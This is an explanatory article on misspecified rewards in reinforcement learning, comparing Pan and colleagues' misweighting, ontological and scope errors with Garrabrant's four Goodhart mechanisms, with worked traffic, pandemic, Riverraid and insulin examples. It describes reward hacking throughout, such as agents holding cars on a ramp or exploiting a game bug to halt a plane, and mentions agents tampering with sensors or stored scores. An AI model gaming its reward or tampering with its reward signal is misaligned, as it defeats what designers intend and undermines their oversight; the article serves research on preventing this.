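# Misweighting, ontological and scope errors: a classification of misspecified rewards, compared with the four kinds of Goodhart failure

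## What is a misspecified reward, and what can a classification of them sort?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a formula called the reward function scores the result. Training changes the agent so that it earns higher scores. The designer who supplies the reward function may fail to capture in it what they want. A reward is misspecified when an agent that scored as high as possible would do worse, by the designer's own standard, than some other agent could have done.

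A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action, or the probabilities of several actions, in each situation. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game or a car journey, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Researchers often count later rewards for less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … . *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses this form and ranks policies by their average return alone, however odd their behaviour may look.

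The reward function is easy to write for a few tasks. In chess, a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position is enough (Van Roy, 2025, *Reward Learning*). Keeping the queen needs no separate reward because it matters only as far as it helps to win. For most tasks people would like to delegate, the reward function is much harder to write.

### True reward and proxy reward

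Suppose a company wants to recommend videos that its viewers will be glad they watched. This satisfaction is hard to measure, but the server logs already record watch time, so the engineers reward the recommender for that. The true reward is the function that scores behaviour the way the designer wants it scored, in this case by viewers' satisfaction. The proxy reward is the function the agent trains on, in this case watch time.

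Suppose one policy shows a viewer three ten-minute cooking lessons, and the viewer values all three. Another shows 55 minutes of videos that keep promising a payoff, and the viewer values one of them. The first policy's return is 30 if the reward counts minutes watched and 3 if it counts videos the viewer valued. The second policy's returns are 55 and 1, so training on watch time favours it.

The example is simplified, but YouTube has faced the same difficulty. According to its own account, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, the company learned in 2011 that people often clicked on videos without watching them. It added watch time to its signals in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because viewers regret some of the hours they spend watching. The company then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on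 videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few viewers answer surveys, so a machine learning model predicts the missing ratings, which makes the improved measure a proxy as well. YouTube's help pages now list long-term viewer satisfaction among the system's goals. The trade publication PPC Land quotes a director of the company, Beaupré, on the limits of measuring this: "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value."

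Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the same case to introduce their subject in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They say designers settle for a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimise than the true reward. Outside a laboratory, nobody has the true reward as a formula, so whether a policy does badly by it is partly a matter of judgement. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by writing both functions themselves. They trained agents on the proxy and scored them by the function they had stipulated to be the true reward.

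Some gaps between the proxy reward and the true reward do no harm. Skalse and colleagues show this with a household robot that earns points for cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, and the owner, for simplicity, programs in 1 point for each. Whenever the proxy reward is higher for one set of rooms than for another, the true reward is higher too. But if the kitchen is truly worth 3 points, the same simplification can do harm. The attic and bedroom together earn 2 points on the proxy against 1 for the kitchen, but their true worth is 2.5 against 3. If the battery lasts only long enough for one of those two jobs, a robot trained on the proxy will clean the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen.

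### Reward hacking, capability and phase transitions

Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. A misspecified reward makes such behaviour possible, but a weak agent may never find it.

Researchers define "badly" in different ways. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank any two policies in opposite orders. This standard is very strict. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only when both functions rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy meets, and it defines hacking as optimising the proxy but ending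 up with less true reward than the base policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as an agent trained on the exact negative of the true reward, which would do terribly but which it would be strange to describe as hacking a proxy.

Pan and colleagues mostly compare agents with one another, looking for cases where a more capable agent earns more proxy reward but less true reward than a less capable agent trained on the same proxy. This test can disagree with Laidlaw's, because an agent whose true reward falls from excellent to mediocre has got worse but may still beat Laidlaw's base policy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, finds that they still use "reward hacking" loosely for several distinct things, including gaming the visible tests and tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and argues against combining these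 into one rate.

Capability here means how large a set of policies an agent can find, which Pan and colleagues also call optimization power. They varied it mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. Larger networks do not always make more capable agents, so as a check they also varied the number of training steps, how finely the agent could set its actions, and how good its observations were.

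In several of these experiments, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain level of capability, and agents above that level behaved visibly differently from those below it. Pan and colleagues call such a threshold a phase transition, a term from physics. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) calls a change in kind that results from an increase in scale "emergence", and counts it as a phase transition only if it is sudden. The practical worry is that designers may get no warning of such a change. In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) described two rewards for traffic control, average speed and average commute time, that a designer might have thought basically the same and, with small networks, had no reason to think different.

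### Goodhart's law and the two classifications

The general idea is older than this research and comes from economics. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. In the early 1970s, central banks had started to guide policy by measures of the money supply that had moved steadily with incomes and prices, and in many cases the relation then failed. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this in a paper on monetary management in the United Kingdom, written for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976 and lists it as the first reference to the law. Goodhart has since called the remark "a throwaway line in a speech", as Radix UK's *Big data* reports.

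In its original sense, Goodhart's law concerns relations that are real but depend on the policies and institutions in force when the data were collected. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which predict weddings and, a year or so later, births. A government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

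Goodhart's law describes an outcome but not how it comes about. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that proxies fail under optimisation through at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The proposal appeared in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, posted on 30 December 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. David Manheim helped turn the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which went up on the preprint server arXiv in March 2018. The paper keeps the four categories and divides some of them further.

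The other classification came four years after the post, from academic machine learning. Pan, at the California Institute of Technology, and Bhatia and Steinhardt, at the University of California, Berkeley, presented an early version of their paper at a workshop on deep reinforcement learning at NeurIPS 2021. They published the full paper at ICLR 2022; NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the field's main conferences. Skalse and colleagues describe the paper as the first peer-reviewed work, to their knowledge, to focus specifically on reward hacking. Most of it reports experiments with nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards. A short passage sorts the nine into misweighting, ontological and scope errors to help readers interpret them. Roughly, a misweighting error gives goals the wrong relative importance, an ontological error uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept, and a scope error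 measures the right quantity over too small a domain.

### Sorting mistakes and sorting mechanisms

These two lists have different subjects. Misweighting, ontological and scope errors are mistakes in a formula, and they are present before any agent has trained on it. Garrabrant's categories are ways in which optimisation separates a proxy from a goal, and they come into play only when somebody selects or acts on the strength of the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues keep them apart when they review earlier work. They place Manheim and Garrabrant with the theoretical accounts that treat reward hacking as a case of Goodhart's law, and credit Pan and colleagues with categorising types of misspecification. (Other principles are possible. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for one, sorts by the part of the system that an agent exploits.)

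Medicine has long sorted illnesses both by their cause and by what is going wrong in the body. Smoking can lead to lung cancer, emphysema or a heart attack, and a heart attack can result from smoking, years of high blood pressure or inherited high cholesterol. Knowing the cause therefore narrows down the illness without settling it, and knowing the illness only narrows down the cause. The two classifications are also useful to different people. A health ministry planning a tobacco tax needs to know about causes, while a surgeon needs to know which artery is blocked.

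A single proxy can likewise fail in several ways, depending on what people do with it. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the 2018 article, illustrates all four mechanisms with height and basketball skill. A scout who uses height as a proxy for skill and picks the tallest candidate will usually miss the best one, because skill also depends on other things. At extreme heights, the relation between the two no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. A coach who put the team in thick-soled shoes would make the players taller without improving their skill. (MIRI's example of this mechanism swaps the proxy and the goal, and has somebody take up basketball to grow taller.) And players who know that scouts select for height may lie about theirs.

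Different mistakes can also have the same outcome. Pan and colleagues trained some agents to control cars in a traffic simulator, where the true reward combined short commutes with gentle driving. One proxy penalised lane changes too lightly (misweighting), another replaced commute time with average speed (ontological), and a third measured speed only near a merge (scope). All three led to a phase transition with a sharp drop in true reward, but we would need to examine each agent more closely to tell whether the mechanism was also the same.

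Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the same mistake can cause failure through different mechanisms. Suppose a regulator misunderstands the causal relationship between a measure and a goal. If the regulator intervenes, the result is a causal failure. If the regulator only selects among existing cases, the same misunderstanding can produce an extremal failure or a worse regressional one. Steele's rings show how much this difference can matter. Someone who selected towns with few ring sales would probably find fewer births there, with some noise, but a government that restricted ring sales would barely reduce births.

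The two lists therefore require different evidence. One can often name the mistake by comparing the proxy reward with the true reward, without training an agent. But this requires a true reward to compare with, which Pan and colleagues had only because they wrote it. To name the mechanism, one must know how the proxy and the goal moved together beforehand, and who did what to raise the proxy. In YouTube's early trouble with clicks, the mistake was using clicks to stand in for satisfaction, but the mechanism is less clear. The company's own example is a viewer looking for tennis highlights who keeps opening videos with misleading titles, which suggests that uploaders had learned what attracts clicks. But even if nobody had tried to game it, a recommender with the same reward function could have drifted towards videos that people open and abandon.

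## What exactly are misweighting, ontological and scope errors?

Pan and colleagues define the three types in one short list and illustrate each with traffic.

A misweighting error occurs when the proxy and the true reward "capture the same desiderata, but differ on their relative importance". A desideratum is something the designer cares about, and a reward usually combines several. In the example, the true reward combines short commutes with low acceleration, which the designer includes to reduce carbon emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight penalises emissions too lightly.

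An ontological error occurs when the two functions "use different desiderata to capture the same concept". In the example, the concept is congestion, which a designer could measure by the length of the average commute or the speed of the average car. "Desiderata" has to mean something slightly different here, since the designer cares about congestion, and commute time and speed are only measures of it.

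A scope error occurs when the proxy measures the desired outcomes over only part of the domain, such as a limited area or time. A city that cannot afford to monitor speeds on all its roads might monitor only the highways, and so push congestion onto local streets.

Pan and colleagues give no formulas for the three types. The formal reading below is not theirs, but it makes the definitions precise enough to test.

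### A formal reading

Suppose the true reward of a policy is a weighted sum of measurements:

R = w₁m₁(D₁) + w₂m₂(D₂) + …

Each m is a quantity, such as mean commute time. Each D is the domain over which the designer measures that quantity, meaning which cars, roads and hours. Each w is a weight, which is negative for quantities the designer wants to reduce. The proxy reward has the same form.

A misweighting error changes one or more of the weights and nothing else. Doubling every weight does not count, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. An ontological error replaces one of the quantities with another that stands for the same concept. A scope error shrinks one of the domains.

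Any of these changes may turn out to be harmless, in which case the proxy is not misspecified.

### One road, three errors

In one example, a 1 km road has eighteen cars on the highway and two on a ramp waiting to join it. An agent chooses among three plans for an episode of 300 seconds. In a gentle merge, the highway cars slow down a little to let the ramp cars in. In a hard merge, every car accelerates and brakes more sharply, which saves a little time. In the third plan, the ramp cars stop for the whole episode and the highway cars never have to slow down. A car that has not arrived by the end counts as having a 300-second commute.

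| | Gentle merge | Hard merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of highway cars (m/s) | 26 | 27.5 | 30 |
| Speed of ramp cars (m/s) | 20 | 20.5 | 0 |
| Mean speed, all cars (m/s) | 25.4 | 26.8 | 27 |
| Mean commute, all cars (s) | 39.6 | 37.6 | 60 |
| Mean size of acceleration (m/s²) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Let the true reward be minus the mean commute, minus 10 times the mean acceleration. The gentle merge then scores −44.6, the hard merge −47.6 and stopping −61, so the gentle merge is best.

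Replacing mean commute with mean speed is an ontological error. The best plan is then to stop the ramp cars, which gives a mean speed of 27 m/s, against 25.4 m/s for the gentle merge. The two measures would agree if all the cars drove at the same speed, but a stationary car only adds zero to the total of the speeds, while its commute keeps growing until the episode ends. Stopping also involves the least acceleration, so no weight on the acceleration penalty, however large, would make the agent merge. Larger networks found much the same plan in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator.

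If the designer also measures speed only on the highway, the incentive to stop gets stronger because the average no longer includes the two stationary cars. The average is now 26 m/s for the gentle merge and 30 m/s for stopping, so the advantage of stopping has grown from 1.6 m/s to 4 m/s.

That proxy contains two errors because it measures the wrong quantity over too small a domain. A pure scope error would keep commute time but measure it only for the highway cars. Their mean commute is 38.5 seconds in the gentle merge and 33.3 if the ramp cars stop, so this proxy also favours stopping. Limiting the measurement period can also favour stopping. If the designer stops the clock at 90 seconds and counts every unfinished commute as 90, the mean commute is 39 seconds with stopping and 39.6 with the gentle merge.

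In misweighting, the reward measures the right quantities over the right domain but gives them the wrong weights. If the weight on acceleration is lowered from 10 to 2, the gentle merge scores −40.6 and the hard merge −39.6. The agent therefore chooses the hard merge, which saves two seconds but is rougher than the designer wants. Lowering the weight to 5 would have done no harm, because the gentle merge stays best for any weight between about 4 and 51.

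Above 51, the agent stops the ramp cars, so a designer who put far too much weight on smooth driving would get the same behaviour as one who measured speed instead of commute time, or one who forgot about the ramp. We therefore cannot tell the type of error from the behaviour alone.

### Is a missing desideratum a weight of zero?

Pan and colleagues distinguish ignoring a desideratum from misweighting it, even though ignoring it is formally the same as giving it a weight of zero, which ought to make it an extreme case of misweighting. In their pandemic simulator, the true reward balances economic, health and political costs. They call a proxy that penalises health costs too lightly a misweighting, and a proxy that ignores political cost an ontological error.

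Their wording partly supports this. A proxy that ignores political cost does not capture the same desiderata as the true reward, so it doesn't fit the definition of misweighting. It fits the ontological definition only if the "concept" is as broad as good pandemic policy, which the true reward captures with three quantities and the proxy with two. But almost any error would count as ontological if concepts could be that broad.

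Two more of their four ontological proxies stretch the definition in this way. One comes from Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and destroys enemies. The true reward is the game score, while the proxy rewards the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, which adds a desideratum that the true reward does not contain. The other comes from a simulator in which the agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The true reward measures cost, but the proxy measures the risk to the patient's health, which is a different concept. Only the proxy that substitutes speed for commute time clearly replaces one measure of a concept with another measure of the same concept.

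In practice, Pan and colleagues seem to have followed a simpler rule. An error is misweighting if the proxy has the right quantities but the wrong weights on them, and ontological if it has the wrong set of quantities.

On the invented road, the agent chooses the hard merge whether the weight on acceleration is 2, 0.01 or 0, although under the simpler rule only a weight of 0 would be an ontological error. The repairs differ, however, because someone who has underweighted a quantity can raise its weight, while someone who has left it out must first notice that it is missing and then find a way to measure it, which would not be easy for political cost.

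There is also a mathematical reason to treat omission separately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy leaves out some of them, the "unmentioned attributes". The person always prefers more of each attribute, but resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

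Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because well-being is hard to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero. The best outcome is then 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

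Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could lower one slightly and use the resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. They add that this is not surprising and may not be bad, since the lowest level could be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when extra units of each attribute add less and less utility or take more and more resources to produce. Under these conditions, the robot will end up below any given level of utility, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

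Both theorems hold for any proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, so getting the weights among those attributes right gives no protection. But neither theorem covers a proxy that gives every attribute some weight. Suppose the true utility is a sum, the gains from raising each attribute further shrink towards zero, and the proxy counts one attribute at a hundredth of its proper value. As the robot lowers that attribute to raise the others, its gains shrink until they are smaller than a hundredth of the loss, and it stops. If the weight were zero, the robot would keep lowering the attribute to its minimum.

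Leaving out an attribute is closest to misweighting under Pan and colleagues' definitions, because the robot measures everything else correctly and substitutes nothing for what is missing. However, the way they classified political cost would make the omission an ontological error. The theorems give some reason to prefer the second classification, at least where a neglected attribute can fall a long way, although "ontological" is an odd term for an omission.

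### Does the label depend on how the designer writes the reward?

A scope error can also fit more than one category. On the invented road, the mean commute of all twenty cars is 0.9 times the highway mean plus 0.1 times the ramp mean. A designer who measures only the highway changes these weights to 1 and 0. We could call this a scope error, a misweighting or, if short waits on the ramp are a separate goal, an omission.

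Another version of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning-robot example can be read in all these ways. All three rooms are truly worth 1 point each, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One could call a clean kitchen a missing desideratum, or call a clean house the only desideratum and say that the proxy measures it in two rooms out of three. The robot behaves the same either way. Leaving out the kitchen alone is safe, because the proxy never scores a truly worse plan above a better one. Leaving out the bedroom as well is unsafe, because the proxy then scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are together worth twice as much.

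Every error can also be described as a misweighting. Skalse and colleagues write the value of a policy as a sum over all pairs of a situation and an action. Each term is the reward for that pair multiplied by how often the policy produces it, with later occurrences discounted. Commute time fits this form if the agent loses a point every second for each car still on the road, and mean speed fits if the description of the situation includes the speeds. The true reward and the proxy are then both weighted sums of the same frequencies and differ only in their weights. But this is little help to a designer, who thinks in terms of commutes and emissions and could not list the situations.

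The label also depends on how far the designer traces a quantity back to its purpose. Pan and colleagues include acceleration in the true reward for the sake of carbon emissions. If they had written emissions into the true reward, using acceleration in their place would have been an ontological error. On the invented road, someone who cares about commutes of any length would call the true reward's 300-second limit a scope error.

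*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines misspecification itself as the proxy's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. One can check this, at least in principle, without breaking either function into parts, but naming the type of error requires an agreed list of parts.

### Do the three types cover every error?

If every error can count as a misweighting, the types are exhaustive, but only trivially. With desiderata of the ordinary kind there are gaps.

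Pan and colleagues have no name for measuring over too large a domain, because they define a scope error as measuring over one that is too small. For example, a city council that wants shorter commutes for its own residents could train a traffic controller on the commutes of everyone who drives in the city. If most drivers are passing through, the controller might keep the main road clear by holding residents on the side streets.

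Another gap in the classification is errors in how the parts of a reward combine. Suppose a hospital needs a surgeon and an anaesthetist for each operation, and a scheduling program earns a point for each surgeon and each anaesthetist on duty. The reward includes the right desiderata and measures them correctly, but a shift with six surgeons and no anaesthetist scores the same as a shift with three of each. Changing the weights will not fix this, because the true reward is not a weighted sum.

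A third kind of error is to reward a step towards the goal as if it were the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give an example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent can earn a large reward by passing through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point. After collecting the reward, it returns to a state where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the reward is 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. This loop earns about 0.97 points per step. Suppose the proxy instead gives 5 points for each step in the intermediate state. The loop then earns about 1.03 per step on the proxy, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the agent stays there and loses a point of true reward at every step.

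This has happened with a hand-written reward. Marklund and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination without ever arriving. One could call this a misweighting, since progress has a positive weight that should be zero, or an ontological error, since the reward uses progress as a proxy for arrival. "Rewarding the means" describes the mistake better than either label.

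A list with overlaps and gaps can still help a designer look for mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* offers another aid, a checklist of eight simple sanity checks for reward functions. It applies the checks to rewards from published research on self-driving cars and finds flaws in almost all of those rewards, so errors in handwritten rewards are evidently common even among specialists.

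### Errors outside the formula

Pan and colleagues wrote all nine of their proxies by hand, but many proxies are the output of a model trained on human judgements, and these go wrong in other ways. Suppose a model predicts how satisfied each viewer will be with a video, and its predictions are right on average but too high for some videos and too low for others. An agent that picks the videos with the highest predictions will tend to pick those that the model overrates, even though the model leaves out no desideratum or group of viewers and has no weight to correct. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies this as a regressional failure, but the list of design errors has no category for it.

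Learned rewards can also be systematically wrong. Marklund and colleagues point out that someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose what they find rewarding in itself, so it can end up rewarding the vegetables themselves when people choose partly for what comes later. The designer never wrote a formula for the reward, and the mistake lies in an assumption about how people choose. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* sorts the failures of learned rewards into model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization, none of which corresponds neatly to one of Pan and colleagues' types.

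Tampering is a different problem, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward signal, for example by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. A traffic controller that fed false readings to the speed sensors could earn a high reward even under a good formula. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and doubt that anyone can sharply separate it from other cases. If the description of the situation includes the state of the sensors, a reward function could in principle penalise interference with them. Tampering would then result from a missing penalty, much like the missing political cost.

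Finally, the fault may lie in the simulator. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A plane that never moves can stay alive indefinitely without shooting, so these agents scored very well on the proxy. Pan and colleagues had already classified this proxy as an ontological error because it penalises shooting. The bug is a separate fault, because it would have helped the agents just as much if the designers had wanted exactly that behaviour, staying alive without shooting.

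## How were the nine faulty rewards built, and what did the agents do?

Pan and colleagues used four existing simulators, which cover highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes. For each of the nine proxy rewards, they trained agents of many sizes.

Each agent consisted of two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that helps to train the actor by estimating how much reward is still to come. Pan and colleagues always made the two networks the same size, and varied that size by changing the number of layers and the number of units in each layer. The largest agents had roughly 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest, depending on the environment.

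The training algorithm also depended on the environment. The traffic and COVID-19 agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The blood glucose agents trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and adds a bonus for varied actions. The Riverraid agents trained with IMPALA, in which many copies of the game run in parallel and send their experience to a single learner. A difference in results between two environments could therefore come partly from the algorithm.

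The table gives the paper's verdict on each proxy. "Yes" in the fourth column means that more capable agents, in most cases those with larger networks, earned less true reward.

| Environment | Proxy reward | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
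| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalises health costs too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
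| Blood glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues describe these rewards in words and refer readers to an appendix for the full details, but the appendix contains only plots. Finding the exact formulas requires reading their code, which is linked from a dataset record, *Reward hacking* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2025). Two later papers that reuse the simulators give formulas or weights for three of the nine cases: average speed, the missing political cost, and health risk in place of cost. These may differ in detail from the 2022 originals. The other six proxies are described only in words, and the descriptions don't show how far the faulty weights were from the right ones. This matters most for the misweighting errors, since a weight that is slightly too low may do no harm.

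The paper describes what the agents did under four of the proxies, one in each environment, and gives only scores for the rest.

### Traffic: holding cars on the ramp

The traffic simulator, Flow, mixes ordinary cars with a few autonomous ones. The ordinary cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the autonomous cars' acceleration. It observes only the position and speed of each of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead and behind. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a version in which the agent receives 50 numbers and returns 10 at each of 300 steps.

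Pan and colleagues used two road networks. In the merge network, cars from an on-ramp join a highway. In the bottleneck network, four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle driving.

In the merge network, the faulty reward used average speed in place of commute time. Agents with small neural networks let the ramp cars join the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger neural networks stopped the autonomous cars on the ramp and kept them there. As on the invented road in the previous section, this raised the average speed but made commutes much longer for the people stuck on the ramp.

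Laidlaw and colleagues later found the same behaviour when they trained their own agents on this proxy, average speed. In their simulations, one autonomous car that stops on the ramp can hold up every car behind it. Their agents earned a median true reward of about −57,400 over five training runs, roughly 25 times worse than the −2,300 or so earned by a policy that imitated ordinary human driving. Agents trained directly on the true reward earned about −900.

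These numbers measure how bad the behaviour is once an agent finds it. They are weak evidence of how often agents will find it, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur. They also used only one network design for the traffic task, with four layers of 512 units, so their experiment does not test whether there is a threshold in network size.

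*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) follows the setup of Laidlaw and colleagues and lists three terms each for the true reward and the proxy. The true reward combines commute time, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front), with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy is the same except that speed replaces commute time.

"Speed" can mean more than one thing, however. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print two traffic rewards based on it. They use both as examples of what a designer might really want, and neither contains commute time. One is simply the mean speed of all the cars. The main term of the other measures how close the cars are to a target speed v*:

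closeness = 1 − (root-mean-square gap between the cars' speeds and v*) / v*

and it counts as zero if it would otherwise be negative.

Suppose there are twenty cars and the target is 30 m/s. If two cars stop on the ramp and the other eighteen drive at 30, the mean speed is 27 m/s and the closeness is 0.68. If all twenty drive at 25 while they merge, the mean speed falls to 25 m/s but the closeness rises to 0.83. This is because closeness squares each car's gap from the target, so two very large gaps count for more than twenty small ones. An agent that maximises mean speed will therefore stop the two cars, while one that maximises closeness will let them merge. Pan and colleagues describe their proxy as average velocity, which matches mean speed, but a verbal description might leave out a detail such as the squaring, which can change what the agent does.

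The other two terms in the second formula would not discourage an autonomous car from standing still on the ramp. The headway penalty applies only to autonomous cars that are moving, and the acceleration penalty only to those that accelerate or brake.

We know less about the other three traffic proxies. Pan and colleagues give less detail about the policies behind the other two falls in true reward, so we can only guess whether the agents trained on speed near the merge also held cars back.

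### COVID-19: restrictions before the outbreak

In the pandemic simulator, each person is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. Settings such as the share of adults, the number of hospitals and the rate of infection come from data on Austin, Texas. The agent acts as a government that sets social distancing rules. The rules have five stages of restriction, and each day the agent moves up one stage, moves down one or stays at the same stage. It receives test results but not the true number of infections.

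Of the two pandemic proxies, only the one that omits political cost did harm as the networks grew. Agents with larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than agents with smaller ones. They scored very well on the proxy because early action kept the use of intensive care low and, by keeping the outbreak small, also kept the average level of restriction low. But they tightened the rules when there was little sign of infection, which Pan and colleagues expect to cause public unrest.

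Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print a formula for each version, with and without the political term. With it, the reward for one day is:

R = −10C − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs| − 10P

C is the share of the population in critical condition, s is the stage of restriction from 0 to 4, and Δs is the change in stage since the day before. P is the political cost. It is zero unless the agent has just raised the stage. If it has, P depends on ρ, the share of the population that was infected, critically ill or dead the day before:

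P = ((0.005 − ρ) / 0.005)² if ρ is below 0.005, and 0 otherwise.

People therefore object most to a new restriction when nobody has been affected, and not at all once half a percent of the population has been.

An invented example shows the effect of the last term, the political one. A cautious government moves up to stage 2 when 0.1% of the population is infected and stays there for 60 days, with an average of 0.05% of the population in critical condition. Its penalty is 2.1 points for the restrictions and 0.3 for the critical cases, or 2.4 in total. A slower government waits until 0.5% are infected, then needs stage 4 for 60 days and has an average of 0.2% in critical condition. Its penalty is 6 points for the restrictions and 1.2 for the critical cases, or 7.2 in total. Both totals leave out the small penalty for changing stage. Without the political term, the cautious government does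 much better. The political term adds 6.4 points for each of the cautious government's two stage increases, which brings its total to 15.2, while the slower government's total stays at 7.2.

The political term is very large compared with the others. Raising restrictions by one stage when nobody is infected carries a penalty of 10 points, the same as 100 days at the strictest stage or one day with the entire population in critical condition. Whether the agents' policy was bad therefore depends heavily on the weight of this term, and someone who thought early restrictions did little political harm might well prefer what the larger networks did. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives the same weights of 10 for infections, 0.1 for the stage and 10 for the political term, but 0.01 instead of 0.02 for changes of stage. The matching weights probably come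 from shared code, but the match does not establish that Pan and colleagues used them in 2022.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents on the proxy without political cost. Their median true reward was −29.6, compared with −12.3 for a policy that imitated a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that real governments had used, and −2.7 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents seem to be able to fail on this proxy in more than one way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a policy that keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low, whereas Pan and colleagues' larger agents kept the average level of restriction down.

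### Riverraid: the pacifist run

In Riverraid, the agent sees the screen's raw pixels and picks one of eighteen actions, which are combinations of moving and shooting. Neither proxy lowered the true reward as the networks grew.

For the misweighting proxy, the true reward is for keeping the plane alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalises jerky movement too lightly. For the other proxy, the true reward is the ordinary game score, but the proxy penalises shooting, a setup Pan and colleagues call a pacifist run.

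With the pacifist proxy, larger networks raised both the proxy and the true reward, even though the player normally scores by destroying enemies. The agents with larger networks flew better, shot less often and survived much longer, and they collected points for passing checkpoints along the river. The extra points from flying further more than made up for the enemies they left alone.

The agents that used the bug to halt the plane are the clearest case of reward hacking in Riverraid. They do not appear as a "yes" in the table because it records the trend across network sizes, not the behaviour of individual agents.

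### Blood glucose: a healthier patient at a higher price

The glucose simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for modelling patients with type 1 diabetes. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a slightly inaccurate glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the agent sees the last four hours of readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. That makes 48 readings and 48 doses, which fits the 96 numbers that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports. An episode in that paper lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days.

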